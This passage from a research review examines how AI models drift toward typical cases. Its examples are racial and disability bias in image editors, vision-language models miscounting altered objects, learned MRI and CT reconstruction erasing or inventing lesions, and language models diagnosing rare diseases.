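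Human raters reported only about a third as much skin lightening as the automated scores showed. Seo and colleagues recruited 30 people to rate 500 of the same edits on a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher numbers mean lighter skin. The human averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the automated judges. The researchers had told the automated judges each person's race, which could have influenced their scores. Human ratings still differed significantly between racial groups, and the average human scores for race change were close to the automated ones. The evidence for unequal treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much the editors lighten skin, but it comes from only 12 portraits per group.

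Describing the person in the prompt partly remedies the problem. For 500 of the edits, Seo and colleagues had a model list visible features, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", and put the description before the editing instruction. They analyzed how this affected race change in FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the highest average race-change score. The reported improvement was largest for Black and Indian people and close to zero for white people, whose results had little room to improve.

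The reported size of this effect can't be right if it describes average edits. The reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups, but the editor's average score started at 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The direction is more credible, because human raters also saw less change in the person when the prompt included a description. The requested edits also succeeded less fully with descriptions, by 0.43 points on average.

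Seo and colleagues also report that two editors shifted people toward the stereotypical gender for an occupation in 84% and 86% of edits. However, the editors may simply have followed the pronouns in the prompts, since most of the 50 prompts contained a "he" or "she" that matched the stereotype.

### Missing limbs and default wheelchairs

Image-editing models sometimes left out the unusual feature requested. When Seo and colleagues asked for a Black man in his forties to have a congenital disability, one result was nearly identical to the original portrait. A request to show an Indian woman as a wheelchair user changed little except the lighting. Across all instructions, Step1X-Edit failed to make or barely made 21.6% of the edits, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit. The true rates may be higher, because human raters scored all three models lower on following instructions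 than the automated judges did.

Much of the evidence on real people with unusual bodies comes from individual cases. *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025) reports on Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia who was born without her left forearm. In the summer of 2025, she gave ChatGPT a full-length photo and asked for a better headshot, specifying that her left arm ended below the elbow. According to Digital Watch's *A Paralympian’s fight to be seen by AI*, every image showed her with two arms or a prosthetic.

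Those two errors move toward different averages. Most people have two arms, while a prosthetic may be typical of pictures of people who are missing part of an arm. The chatbot told Smith that it lacked the data to make such an image, but a chatbot's explanation of how it works is weak evidence. A few months later, after reported updates, the same service drew her correctly, so the problem wasn't permanent, though one success doesn't show how often the new version gets it right.

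*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) examined what models draw when a prompt mentions a disability without describing a particular body, using 119,680 images from 17 models. All of the models consistently drew wheelchairs when prompts mentioned disability in general, although most disabled people don't use one. The paper attributes this to models giving too much weight to features that strongly signal disability. A feature can do so even if it is uncommon among disabled people, as long as it is much rarer among everyone else.

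Image models show disabled people in wheelchairs by default, which makes the group look far more uniform than it is. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which disabled people judged generated images. The participants found that the equipment was sometimes more prominent than the person using it, and that the people in the images were white by default.

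Image models can also fail to alter familiar objects. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, mention that when they asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. The same model could add a fifth leg to a dog, at least some of the time. After discarding poor images by hand, they had usable pictures of 91 out of 100 well-known animals with one extra leg.

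### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Vo and colleagues made those pictures to test whether vision-language models can detect what is unusual in them. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but were right 2% of the time on animals with an extra leg.

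Across all seven kinds of altered image, 17% of the answers were correct and 76% matched the typical case, such as four legs for a dog. So roughly nine in ten wrong answers were the typical one, which random miscounting would not produce. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, did about as badly.

The models also had trouble counting, even when their prior was weaker. Vo and colleagues weakened it by removing the background, which gives clues about what the object is, and the share of typical answers fell from 76% to 35%. Correct answers rose from 17% to 38%, but other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to 27%, so almost half of the answers that stopped being typical were still wrong.

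Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing component, and it was 95% accurate in a leg-counting test. Information about the extra leg was therefore mostly available before the language component produced an answer. Writing an object's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-stripe logo, reduced the models' accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which also suggests that associations learned from text contribute.

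*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tests the influence of text more directly by keeping the picture and the correct answer the same and changing only the wording around a missing word. In one example, a girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman holds up to her face. With the original caption, the text alone made "nose" 99.8% likely, and the model answered "nose". Rewording the caption reduced this to 14.8%, and the model switched to "face". The published examples are all cases where the rewording worked, so they show that text can change the model's answer but not how often it does.

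The effect also occurs without familiar objects. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which all but one cell followed a pattern. The models counted the marks in the odd cell correctly 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. Models can therefore take the typical case from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely improved accuracy, and so did showing them examples of other altered animals. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but reasoning beyond that point made the answers worse. Models that developers had trained to count were more accurate, at 36%, and gave the typical answer about half as often. In two families of open models, the larger versions gave the typical answer more often than the smaller ones.

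In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary and altered pictures in five areas, including missing body parts, clothing and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%, with errors shifting toward the typical answer. Cropping and enlarging the altered part improved the results of these two commercial models, but made little difference to several open models or worsened their results. The prompts reminded the models of what is usually true before asking the question, which made the test harder than a neutral question would have.

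### How newer models do

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Test results from the second half of 2026 look very different depending on which tasks are included.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, built from examples that at least one of five calibration models had gotten wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and four close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with it much less than with text.

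*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on harder visual tasks, such as counting the connected shapes or separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

These results show that vision is still unreliable in some newer models, but not that their mistakes lean toward the typical. In one of Kelly and colleagues' questions, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a group that have no steam rising from them. A wrong answer could come from a learned association between coffee and steam or from a counting error, and the score doesn't show which.

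## Can a model erase a lesion when it reconstructs a scan?

A model can remove a lesion (an area of damaged or abnormal tissue) when it reconstructs a medical scan, and it can also add one that the patient doesn't have. Scan data gives the model more information than the blurry photographs given to PULSE, but less than the sharp portraits given to editing models. To save time or reduce radiation, the scanner often measures less than a complete image requires, and the model fills in the rest.

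### From measurements to an image

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) doesn't record a picture directly. The scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are wave patterns of different widths that add up to the image. Wide waves carry the overall shapes, and narrow ones carry edges and small details. A complete set of measurements takes a long time, so hospitals speed up the scan by skipping some of them. A typical learned reconstruction then has these steps:

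1. The scanner measures some of the frequencies.
2. A standard formula turns them into a rough image, which has blur or ghost copies because of the gaps.
3. A neural network, trained on rough images and their complete versions, changes the rough image into one that looks complete.
4. In many methods, the program also forces the result to agree with the frequencies that the scanner did measure. Engineers call this data consistency.

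The network relies on its prior to fill gaps in the measurements. Suppose a scanner measured only the sum of two neighboring pixels and got 10. Healthy tissue with values of 5 and 5 would give this sum, and so would a small lesion with values of 2 and 8. If nearly all the training scans had 5 and 5, the network will output 5 and 5, which is consistent with the data even if the patient has the lesion. The two images differ by −3 in one pixel and +3 in the other, and these differences cancel out in the sum. Differences that leave a measurement unchanged make up its null space.

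Other models translate one type of scan into another. For example, FLAIR and T1 are types of MRI image that show the same brain with different contrast, and a model can learn to produce a T1 image from a FLAIR image. In that case the scanner hasn't made any T1 measurements of the patient, so there is nothing to check the T1 image against.

### How the share of tumors in training changed the scans

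In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed that CycleGAN, an early image translation method, can remove tumors from brain scans. CycleGAN trains one network to turn FLAIR images into T1 images and another to distinguish the results from real T1 images. The first network is trained to produce images that the second classifies as real. If all the real T1 images come from healthy brains, the second network can use a tumor to identify an image as generated, so the first learns to remove tumors.

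CycleGAN also requires that another network can turn the T1 image back into the original FLAIR image. The translator can encode the information needed to recover the FLAIR image without drawing a recognizable tumor, so this requirement doesn't guarantee that the tumor stays visible.

Cohen and colleagues used FLAIR training images of which half had tumors, and varied the share of T1 training images with tumors from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new images, 53% of them with tumors, and used an automatic classifier to diagnose the results. The classifier diagnosed tumors in more of the translated images as the share of T1 training images with tumors rose. At 0%, CycleGAN removed tumors from patients' scans, and at 100% it added them to healthy brains.

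They also trained a simpler network on matched pairs of images to minimize the average pixel error. It was the most stable of the three methods they tested and failed mainly when its training data had no tumors. When trained only on slices with tumors, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because a slice with a tumor also contains healthy tissue. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration similarly warn in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) that if a disease is missing from the training data, users should expect false features when the model translates a scan of a patient who has it.

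Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature. The brain images were synthetic, the classifier was only 80% accurate, and no radiologist took part. Because they deliberately changed the share of tumors, the experiment is good evidence of what causes such errors, but not of how often current products make them.

Researchers use similar methods to predict how a scan would look after an injection of contrast agent, which makes tumors stand out. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* tested this on 30 cases. The model sometimes added bright regions that weren't in the real scan, and it brightened only part of some tumors. One patient's real post-contrast scan had dark areas inside the tumor that suggested dead tissue. The synthetic scan didn't show these areas, which weren't clearly visible before the injection, but the tumor was still easy to locate.

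### What the measurements protect

A common way to check a reconstruction is to calculate the measurements it would have produced and compare them with the real ones. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, point out that this check can't detect any change in the null space, whether an erased lesion or an invented blood vessel. Faster scans skip more measurements, which makes the null space larger and the check less informative.

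Whether a reconstruction can erase a lesion depends on how much of the lesion affects the measurements. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, simulated eightfold acceleration on real brain scans and pasted in details from other scans, keeping only the part of each detail that the measurements would miss. A cyst filtered this way still looked realistic, but it hardly changed the measurements, and the network's reconstruction didn't show it. A larger abnormality, labeled as a mass, looked very different after filtering because much of it did affect the measurements. A reconstruction consistent with the measurements therefore couldn't add that mass to a scan without one and, by the same logic, couldn't erase it completely.

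When two images a distance *D* apart fit the same measurements, any single output must be at least *D*/2 away from one of them. In the two-pixel example, the output with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between healthy tissue and the lesion, with values of 3.5 and 6.5. It would show a lesion at half strength, which is wrong whether or not the patient has a lesion. Iagaru and colleagues tested 1,686 pairs of brain images that differed in their ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The network's worst error was usually larger than this minimum, but of the same order of magnitude.

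Sampling several reconstructions, as in posterior sampling for faces, could show that the data allow more than one answer. However, Mai and colleagues note that a model may be confident exactly where it removed a lesion. The samples would then agree with each other even though the lesion is missing from all of them.

Data consistency also has a drawback, because real measurements contain noise. Granstedt and colleagues explain that a network that can't alter the measured part of the image can't remove its noise either. Programs can allow small deviations from the data, but a faint lesion may be no larger than those deviations.

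### Lost and invented lesions in patients

Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, describe a 30-year-old man whose hip they scanned twice. The conventional scan took 3 minutes and 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The accelerated scan took 2 minutes and 3 seconds, and its reconstruction showed cartilage damage in at least 11 consecutive images. The reconstruction software was Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product that its maker, Siemens Healthineers, says has built-in data consistency.

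This error made a healthy joint look diseased, so it moved the image away from what is typical of healthy people. Damaged cartilage might still be typical of the scans the software was trained on, since people often have a hip scanned because it hurts. Bosbach and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of the same product in which image quality was better or unchanged in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% had new artifacts. In two patients, some of these artifacts looked like possible lesions in the temporal lobes, but other images from the same examinations showed that there were no lesions.

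Models can also remove real findings. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday et al., 2026) reproduces an example in which a reconstruction removed the signs of a tear in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) cites a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases. Readers missed five of the metastases on the accelerated images. Small, faint metastases were the most likely to be missing. The study used an unusual scanning protocol, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

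In another study, which Mai and colleagues review, two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain scan with a ten-minute one in 66 paired examinations. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, which can hide small spots whether or not a model reconstructs the scan.

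The model's effect is often hard to separate from the effect of collecting less data. *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* compared a learned method with a conventional one on CT scans at three radiation doses. With the learned method, two readers found 83.0% of the lesions at the standard dose, 65.2% at the medium dose and 58.9% at the low dose. The conventional method did about as well as the learned one at each dose. Most of the loss therefore came from the lower dose, and the learned method didn't recover the missing lesions.

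A model can still change how certain readers are. In *Lung lesion detectability*, removing noise from PET scans, which show a radioactive tracer in the body, made readers use the ratings "probably positive" and "probably negative" less often. Some of this confidence was justified, because their yes-or-no judgments remained reliable down to a simulated tracer dose of 10% of normal, compared with 30% without noise removal.

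The effect can also depend on the reader. *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* measured how well readers distinguished stroke patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the learned reconstruction, the radiology residents' score rose from 0.844 to 0.888, while the neuroradiologists' score fell from 0.911 to 0.857. The change wasn't statistically significant for any single reader. Perhaps the smoother images help beginners but lose faint signs that experts use, though these scores can't confirm it.

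Better reconstruction models can improve lesion detection. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, a newer type of reconstruction raised the average detection score of three readers from 0.797 to 0.842, and all three reported fewer false lesions. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* found a similar gain for tiny brain hemorrhages, from 0.645 to 0.690. Both studies compared one learned method with another, so they don't show how either method compares with a complete conventional scan.

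Haller et al. think invented and disappearing lesions are probably rare at the accelerations recommended for clinical use, but say the problem has been poorly investigated. They asked companies for published research on their commercial products and collected 93 studies covering 12,177 patients. Only 29% of the studies clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions.

### Why image-quality scores miss a lost lesion

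Engineers usually evaluate reconstructions with scores that average the error over the whole image. One of the most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. Mai and colleagues calculate how much it changes when a lesion disappears:

change in PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 + *f* × (*r* − 1))

Here *f* is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and *r* is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimeters is about 6 millimeters across and takes up about 0.007% of a 1.4-liter brain. Even if the error inside it is 100 times as large as elsewhere, the change is 10 × log₁₀(1.007), or about 0.03 decibels. Squared error is also the same whether a model removes a bright lesion or adds an equally bright false one.

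Radiologists could catch errors that a pixel-based score misses, but only 18 of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed recorded both such a score and a reader's assessment of the same data.

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing small patches of the image with a complete scan instead of averaging over the whole image. In one example, a model that sharpened a CT scan turned a single loop of bowel into two. The result looked like normal anatomy, and the error was obvious only next to the complete scan. Because the method needs a complete scan for comparison, it can test a product before use but can't check the image of a patient who has had only the fast scan.

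### Erasing lesions on purpose

Some researchers use the pull toward healthy anatomy to find disease. In unsupervised anomaly detection, a model learns what healthy scans look like without anyone having to label lesions. A common version works as follows:

1. Train a model to rebuild scans of healthy people.
2. Give it a patient's scan, which it compresses or covers with noise and then rebuilds.
3. Subtract the rebuilt scan from the original, pixel by pixel.
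4. Mark the places where the difference exceeds a threshold, and add up the differences to get a score for the whole scan.

If the model redraws a lesion as healthy tissue, the lesion shows up in the difference between the original scan and the model's version. This is safer than erasing a lesion during reconstruction, because the doctor still has the original scan.

An invented example with a threshold of 10 shows how the method can fail:

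| Region | Brightness in the scan | Brightness after rebuilding | Difference | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary healthy tissue | 50 | 46 | 4 | No |
| Lesion redrawn as healthy | 80 | 55 | 25 | Yes |
| Unusual but healthy anatomy | 30 | 48 | 18 | Yes, wrongly |
| Lesion copied faithfully | 80 | 78 | 2 | No, missed |
| Faint lesion | 56 | 52 | 4 | No, missed |

No threshold finds the two missed lesions without also flagging ordinary tissue.

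*Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of work since 2018, found that results were generally best for brain tumors, which are typically large and confined to one area. But the published scores may overstate how well the models would work in practice. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) explains that researchers commonly choose the threshold that gives the best overlap with the true lesions in the test scans. A hospital can't do this for a new patient because it doesn't know where the lesion is.

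Faint lesions are difficult for a model even when it has trained on scans of many healthy people. *A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained a model on scans of 653 healthy people and tested it on data that included 369 patients with brain tumors. In T1 images, where these tumors often differ little in brightness from healthy tissue, the model's estimates of that difference had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true values.

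Copied lesions are a problem because the method needs a model that rebuilds healthy tissue accurately but fails to rebuild diseased tissue. A more powerful model may rebuild both, and according to the 2025 review, more accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee better detection. Diseased scans in the training data make copying more likely, and the review cites evidence that detection can become significantly worse when they make up just 3% of that data. Some studies have nevertheless taken their "healthy" examples from the lesion-free slices of patients' scans.

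The review warns that training on an unrepresentative healthy group can also worsen detection. For example, ventricles tend to grow with age, so a model trained mostly on young adults could wrongly flag a healthy 80-year-old's ventricles as abnormal.

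## Do models mistake rare diseases for common ones?

Language models are usually worse at diagnosing very rare diseases than more common ones, though larger models and models that can look things up do much better than small ones. It is harder to tell whether their wrong answers favor common diseases, because most tests record only whether the model named the right disease. A model can also be wrong because it lacks information about the disease, or because it reasonably chose a more likely one.

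### When the common disease is the right guess

Suppose a common disease is 1,000 times as frequent as a rare one, and a patient's symptoms are 50 times as likely with the rare disease. For every 50 people who have these symptoms because of the rare disease, 1,000 have them because of the common one. A doctor who always diagnoses the common disease from these symptoms is right 20 times out of 21 but misses every patient with the rare one. This is the rational kind of shrinkage, which lowers the average error but increases errors for outliers.

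Now suppose a blood test gives a result that is 100 times as likely with the rare disease as with the common one. If the test is independent of the symptoms, the two findings together are 5,000 times as likely with the rare disease, so the patient is now five times as likely to have it as the common one. A model that still names the common disease is giving too much weight to its prior.

The right prior also depends on where the patients come from. A genetics clinic sees far more rare diseases than a family doctor does, and researchers often test models on sets of cases in which nearly every patient has a rare disease. A model whose prior fits an ordinary practice will do badly on these cases even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

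### How accuracy falls with rarity

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 patient records. Each record lists a patient's findings in standard terms, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. The models received only the findings and named the five most likely diseases in order. Jiang and colleagues classed diseases that affect fewer than 10 people in a million as ultra-rare and the rest as less rare.

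| Correct first guesses | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4, three versions | 40.5–49.5% | 15.8–22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Most of the small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, were about 40% accurate on less-rare diseases. Accuracy also fell steeply within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for 18.2% of the 198 patients whose diseases affect 1 to 9 people in a million, but for only 0.4% (about three) of the 703 patients with even rarer diseases.

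The program in the last row, which is not a language model, compares the patient's findings with a catalog of disease profiles and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. It did almost as well on ultra-rare diseases as on less rare ones, so the findings often contain enough information to identify an ultra-rare disease.

The comparison favors the program in two ways. The program chooses among 8,553 cataloged genetic diseases, while a language model can name anything, including common ailments that aren't in the catalog. Some of the profiles also come from the same publications as the patient records. The 25.6% figure is already corrected for part of this overlap. A stricter correction, which Jiang and colleagues consider excessive, lowers it to 5.2%. The program was right on 23.0% of 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections.

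### A ceiling that confidence can't raise

A hospital might try to make a weak model safe by using only its most confident answers and sending the other patients to a specialist. This can't work if the model is right too rarely. If it is right about a share *p* of all patients and the hospital uses its answers for a share *c*, then

accuracy on the answered cases ≤ *p*/*c*

If a model is right about a fraction *p* of patients and a hospital uses its answers for a fraction *c* of them, the accuracy of those answers can be at most *p*/*c* (or 100%, if *p*/*c* is larger than 1). For example, the best of the small models diagnoses 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases correctly, which is 46 patients out of 1,000. If the hospital uses its answers for 100 of those 1,000 patients, a perfect confidence score would include all 46 correct answers, and the accuracy would be 46%. No confidence score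 could raise it to 50%, which would take 50 correct answers, because the score only changes which answers the hospital uses.

With a target of 50% accuracy on a tenth of the ultra-rare patients, this test rules out all eight small models and three of the five medical ones. It doesn't rule out DeepSeek-V4, since *p*/*c* is above 1 for all three versions. If a doctor will read the whole list, a case can count as correct when the right disease is anywhere among the five, and then only four of the small models fail.

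For the profile-matching program, a large gap between the scores of its first and second candidates was a good sign that the first was correct. Among the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, it was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% when cases were selected by the first candidate's score alone. These figures depend on the overlap between profiles and records, and the strict correction lowers the 81.0% to 12.3%.

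The gap also tends to be larger when a record lists more findings. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings were in the confident group. Yet the program was right for 19.4% of them, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. A patient at a first appointment would rarely get a confident answer, even when the answer was correct.

### Rare diseases can be famous

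Part of the decline in accuracy comes from a few well-known diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disease that causes tumors on nerves, accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases in the full collection from which Jiang and colleagues drew their sample. When they weighted each disease equally, rather than each patient, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. That was 2 to 6 times their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, down from 9 to 25 times.

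People also tend to write more about common diseases, so a model may do better on them because it has read more about them. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can easily check how often a disease appears in the training data, so Jiang and colleagues used the number of cases of each disease in the collection as a substitute. Among diseases with equal numbers of cases, the gap in accuracy between less-rare and ultra-rare diseases was 15.1 percentage points, almost the same as the 15.9 points without this control. A second method, which paired each less-rare disease with a similarly frequent ultra-rare one, gave a gap of 16.9 points but had only 13 pairs.

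The substitute is crude, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have separated prevalence from how well known a disease is. They also cite a contrary result from RareArena, a set of published case reports. Accuracy there didn't fall as diseases became rarer among patients, but it did vary with how often the diseases appear in the medical database PubMed.

Diseases that are rare among patients can be common in textbooks. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 360 published radiology teaching cases with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Two radiologists scored ten models' diagnoses from 0 to 3, giving less credit when the correct disease was lower on a model's list.

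On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when given only the patient's history, a pattern Wu and colleagues call a "rare-disease premium". OpenAI's o3, for example, averaged 0.60 on rare diseases and 0.37 on common ones. On the hospital cases, seven of the ten models did better on common diseases, also from the history alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning version scored 0.62 on rare diseases and 0.43 on common ones in the teaching cases, but 0.32 on rare diseases and 0.56 on common ones in the hospital cases.

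Teachers choose cases that illustrate a disease well, and because these cases are public, the models may have seen them in training. Either could give the models an advantage on rare diseases that doesn't carry over to ordinary patients. But only 31 of the hospital cases were rare diseases, and the advantage returned for five models when they also received images selected by a radiologist. With images, o3 scored 1.15 on the rare diseases and 0.76 on the common ones. Some rare diseases may be easy to recognize on a scan.

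### Does the model know the disease?

A model that has never learned about a disease can't diagnose it, whatever its prior. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, describe a small model trained on rare-disease cases. It was right 47.6% of the time on diseases in its training set and 7.0% of the time on diseases that weren't.

In Jiang and colleagues' test, the models listed five diseases for each case. If a model knew the right disease but ranked a more common one above it, the right disease should often appear in second or third place. The small models included it anywhere on the list in only 2.2% to 8.4% of ultra-rare cases. In most of the others, they probably didn't connect the findings with the disease, although a very strong pull toward more common diseases could also fill all five places. Even the best version of DeepSeek-V4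 improved only from 22.4% when just first place counted to 26.6% when all five places did.

In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) tried to compare a model's diagnoses of common and rare diseases without gaps in its knowledge affecting the result. They asked GPT-5.4 how likely each symptom was with each of 18 diseases, then generated patients by drawing symptoms at random with these probabilities. GPT-5.4 questioned the simulated patients and diagnosed them. Its score combined its accuracy on the patients it diagnosed with the share of patients it gave a diagnosis. It scored 95 out of 100 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, even though the patients were generated from its own estimates.

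Kesmen and colleagues also tested MoBayes, a system in which a small language model handles the conversation and a separate program calculates the probabilities. It scored 83 on common diseases and 84 on rare ones. They conclude that GPT-5.4 has the relevant knowledge but can't use it consistently.

A strong prior could produce the same pattern. Over all patients, GPT-5.4 scored 84 and MoBayes 83, so GPT-5.4 gained on common diseases roughly what it lost on rare ones. The test patients came from a pool with equally many cases of each disease. In such a group, a doctor who correctly expects common diseases to be common would do too well on those diseases and badly on the rest. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since there were only 50 patients.

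Kesmen and colleagues tested the effect of the prior directly, but in MoBayes, not GPT-5.4. They used DDxPlus, a large dataset of artificial patients that covers 49 diseases, the most common about 200 times as frequent as the rarest. MoBayes diagnosed 50 of these patients twice, once with a prior based on how common each disease is in the dataset and once with a uniform prior, which treats all 49 as equally likely at the start.

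| Diseases | Patients | Correct with the prevalence prior | Correct with the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Medium | 17 | 13 (76%) | 11 (65%) |
| Rare | 13 | 8 (62%) | 10 (77%) |
| All | 50 | 35 (70%) | 35 (70%) |

The difference for rare diseases is in the direction probability theory predicts, and the total didn't change. But each difference amounts to only two patients. The program also asked at least 12 questions before it could settle on a diagnosis, and the answers usually outweighed the starting probabilities.

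GPT-5.4 showed no clear disadvantage for rare diseases on DDxPlus. Its first guess was right for 55% of patients with common diseases, 71% with diseases of medium frequency and 54% with rare ones. Kesmen and colleagues describe a sharp decline on rare diseases, but they base this on the combined score, which was 67 for common diseases and 61 for rare ones. The experiment with GPT-5.4's own patients is therefore suggestive, and a larger one is needed to show whether the effect is real.

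### Which diseases do the wrong answers name?

To show that models pull diagnoses toward common diseases, researchers have to examine the wrong answers. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) did this in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*. They gave four Chinese models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage in several parts of the body. The models made a first diagnosis from the medical history and a final one after seeing examination and test results.

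| | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| COPD | 82–89% | 82–93% |
| Relapsing polychondritis | 7–36% | 25–79% |

The extra evidence helped much more with the rare disease. The best model, Doubao, went from 36% to 79%. Good reasoning would also produce this pattern, since a few symptoms are usually not enough to make a rare disease the most likely explanation.

Two raters then classified the mistakes in the final diagnoses. The models had missed relapsing polychondritis 55 times, sometimes making more than one kind of mistake. In nine of these misses, the model had identified clues to the rare disease but still diagnosed a common one. The most frequent mistake, made 21 times, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that should have ruled something out. In 14 cases, the model overlooked a telling feature of the disease.

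In about one in six misses, the model clearly gave the common disease as its diagnosis against the evidence. These nine cases came from three of the four models, and DeepSeek-V3 had none. The true share may be higher, because Wang and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had identified the clues. A model that fails to account for a normal test result can also arrive at a common disease that the result should have ruled out.

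Counting how many wrong diagnoses are more common than the correct one would exaggerate the pull toward common diseases. Relapsing polychondritis is so rare that most of the diseases a doctor would consider instead are more common, so even a model with no bias toward common diseases would usually err toward them. A stronger test would include enough patients with rare diseases and enough with common ones, and count the errors in both directions, as Jalal and colleagues did with cats and dogs. It would also check whether the evidence in each case was strong enough to outweigh the difference in prevalence.

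### Common diseases that look unusual

A patient can also be unusual by having a common disease with uncommon symptoms. In such a case, a tendency to favor common diseases can lead a model to the right diagnosis, while expecting typical symptoms can lead it to a wrong one.

In an invented example, a common disease affects 1,000 people in a city, and 2% of them have an odd combination of symptoms. A rare disease affects 5 people in the same city, and 80% of them have that combination. So 20 people with these symptoms have the common disease and 4 have the rare one. The symptoms match a textbook description of the rare disease, but the common disease is five times as likely. A model that only compares symptoms with textbook descriptions would choose the rare disease and usually be wrong. It would favor the disease whose typical symptoms match over the more common disease, and giving more weight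 to prevalence would correct this error.

*MedEinst* (2026) tests a related problem with pairs of cases. The first case in each pair fits one disease. The second keeps most of the details but changes the few that matter, so that a competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. A model that relies on the overall impression will repeat the first diagnosis. The 15 language models and two agents tested made many such errors. These errors show a pull toward a familiar picture, but they don't show whether models favor common diseases, because the familiar-looking answer isn't necessarily the more common disease.

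Unusual symptoms also make rare diseases harder for models to recognize. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 145 hospital patients whose notes mentioned a rare disease. The notes averaged about 128 findings per patient, many more than the usual test cases. The best model's first guess was right about 20% of the time. The models recognized a disease more often when the patient's findings matched its documented profile. They were asked only for rare diseases, so their wrong answers can't show a preference for common ones.

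Jiang and colleagues made patients less typical by deleting the most distinctive findings from their records. With 30% of findings deleted, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without step-by-step reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6% on ultra-rare diseases, while the profile-matching program's accuracy fell from 25.6% to 16.6%. Some loss was unavoidable because the deleted findings were the best evidence. But with the same incomplete records, the program kept about two thirds of its accuracy, while the language model kept less than a third.

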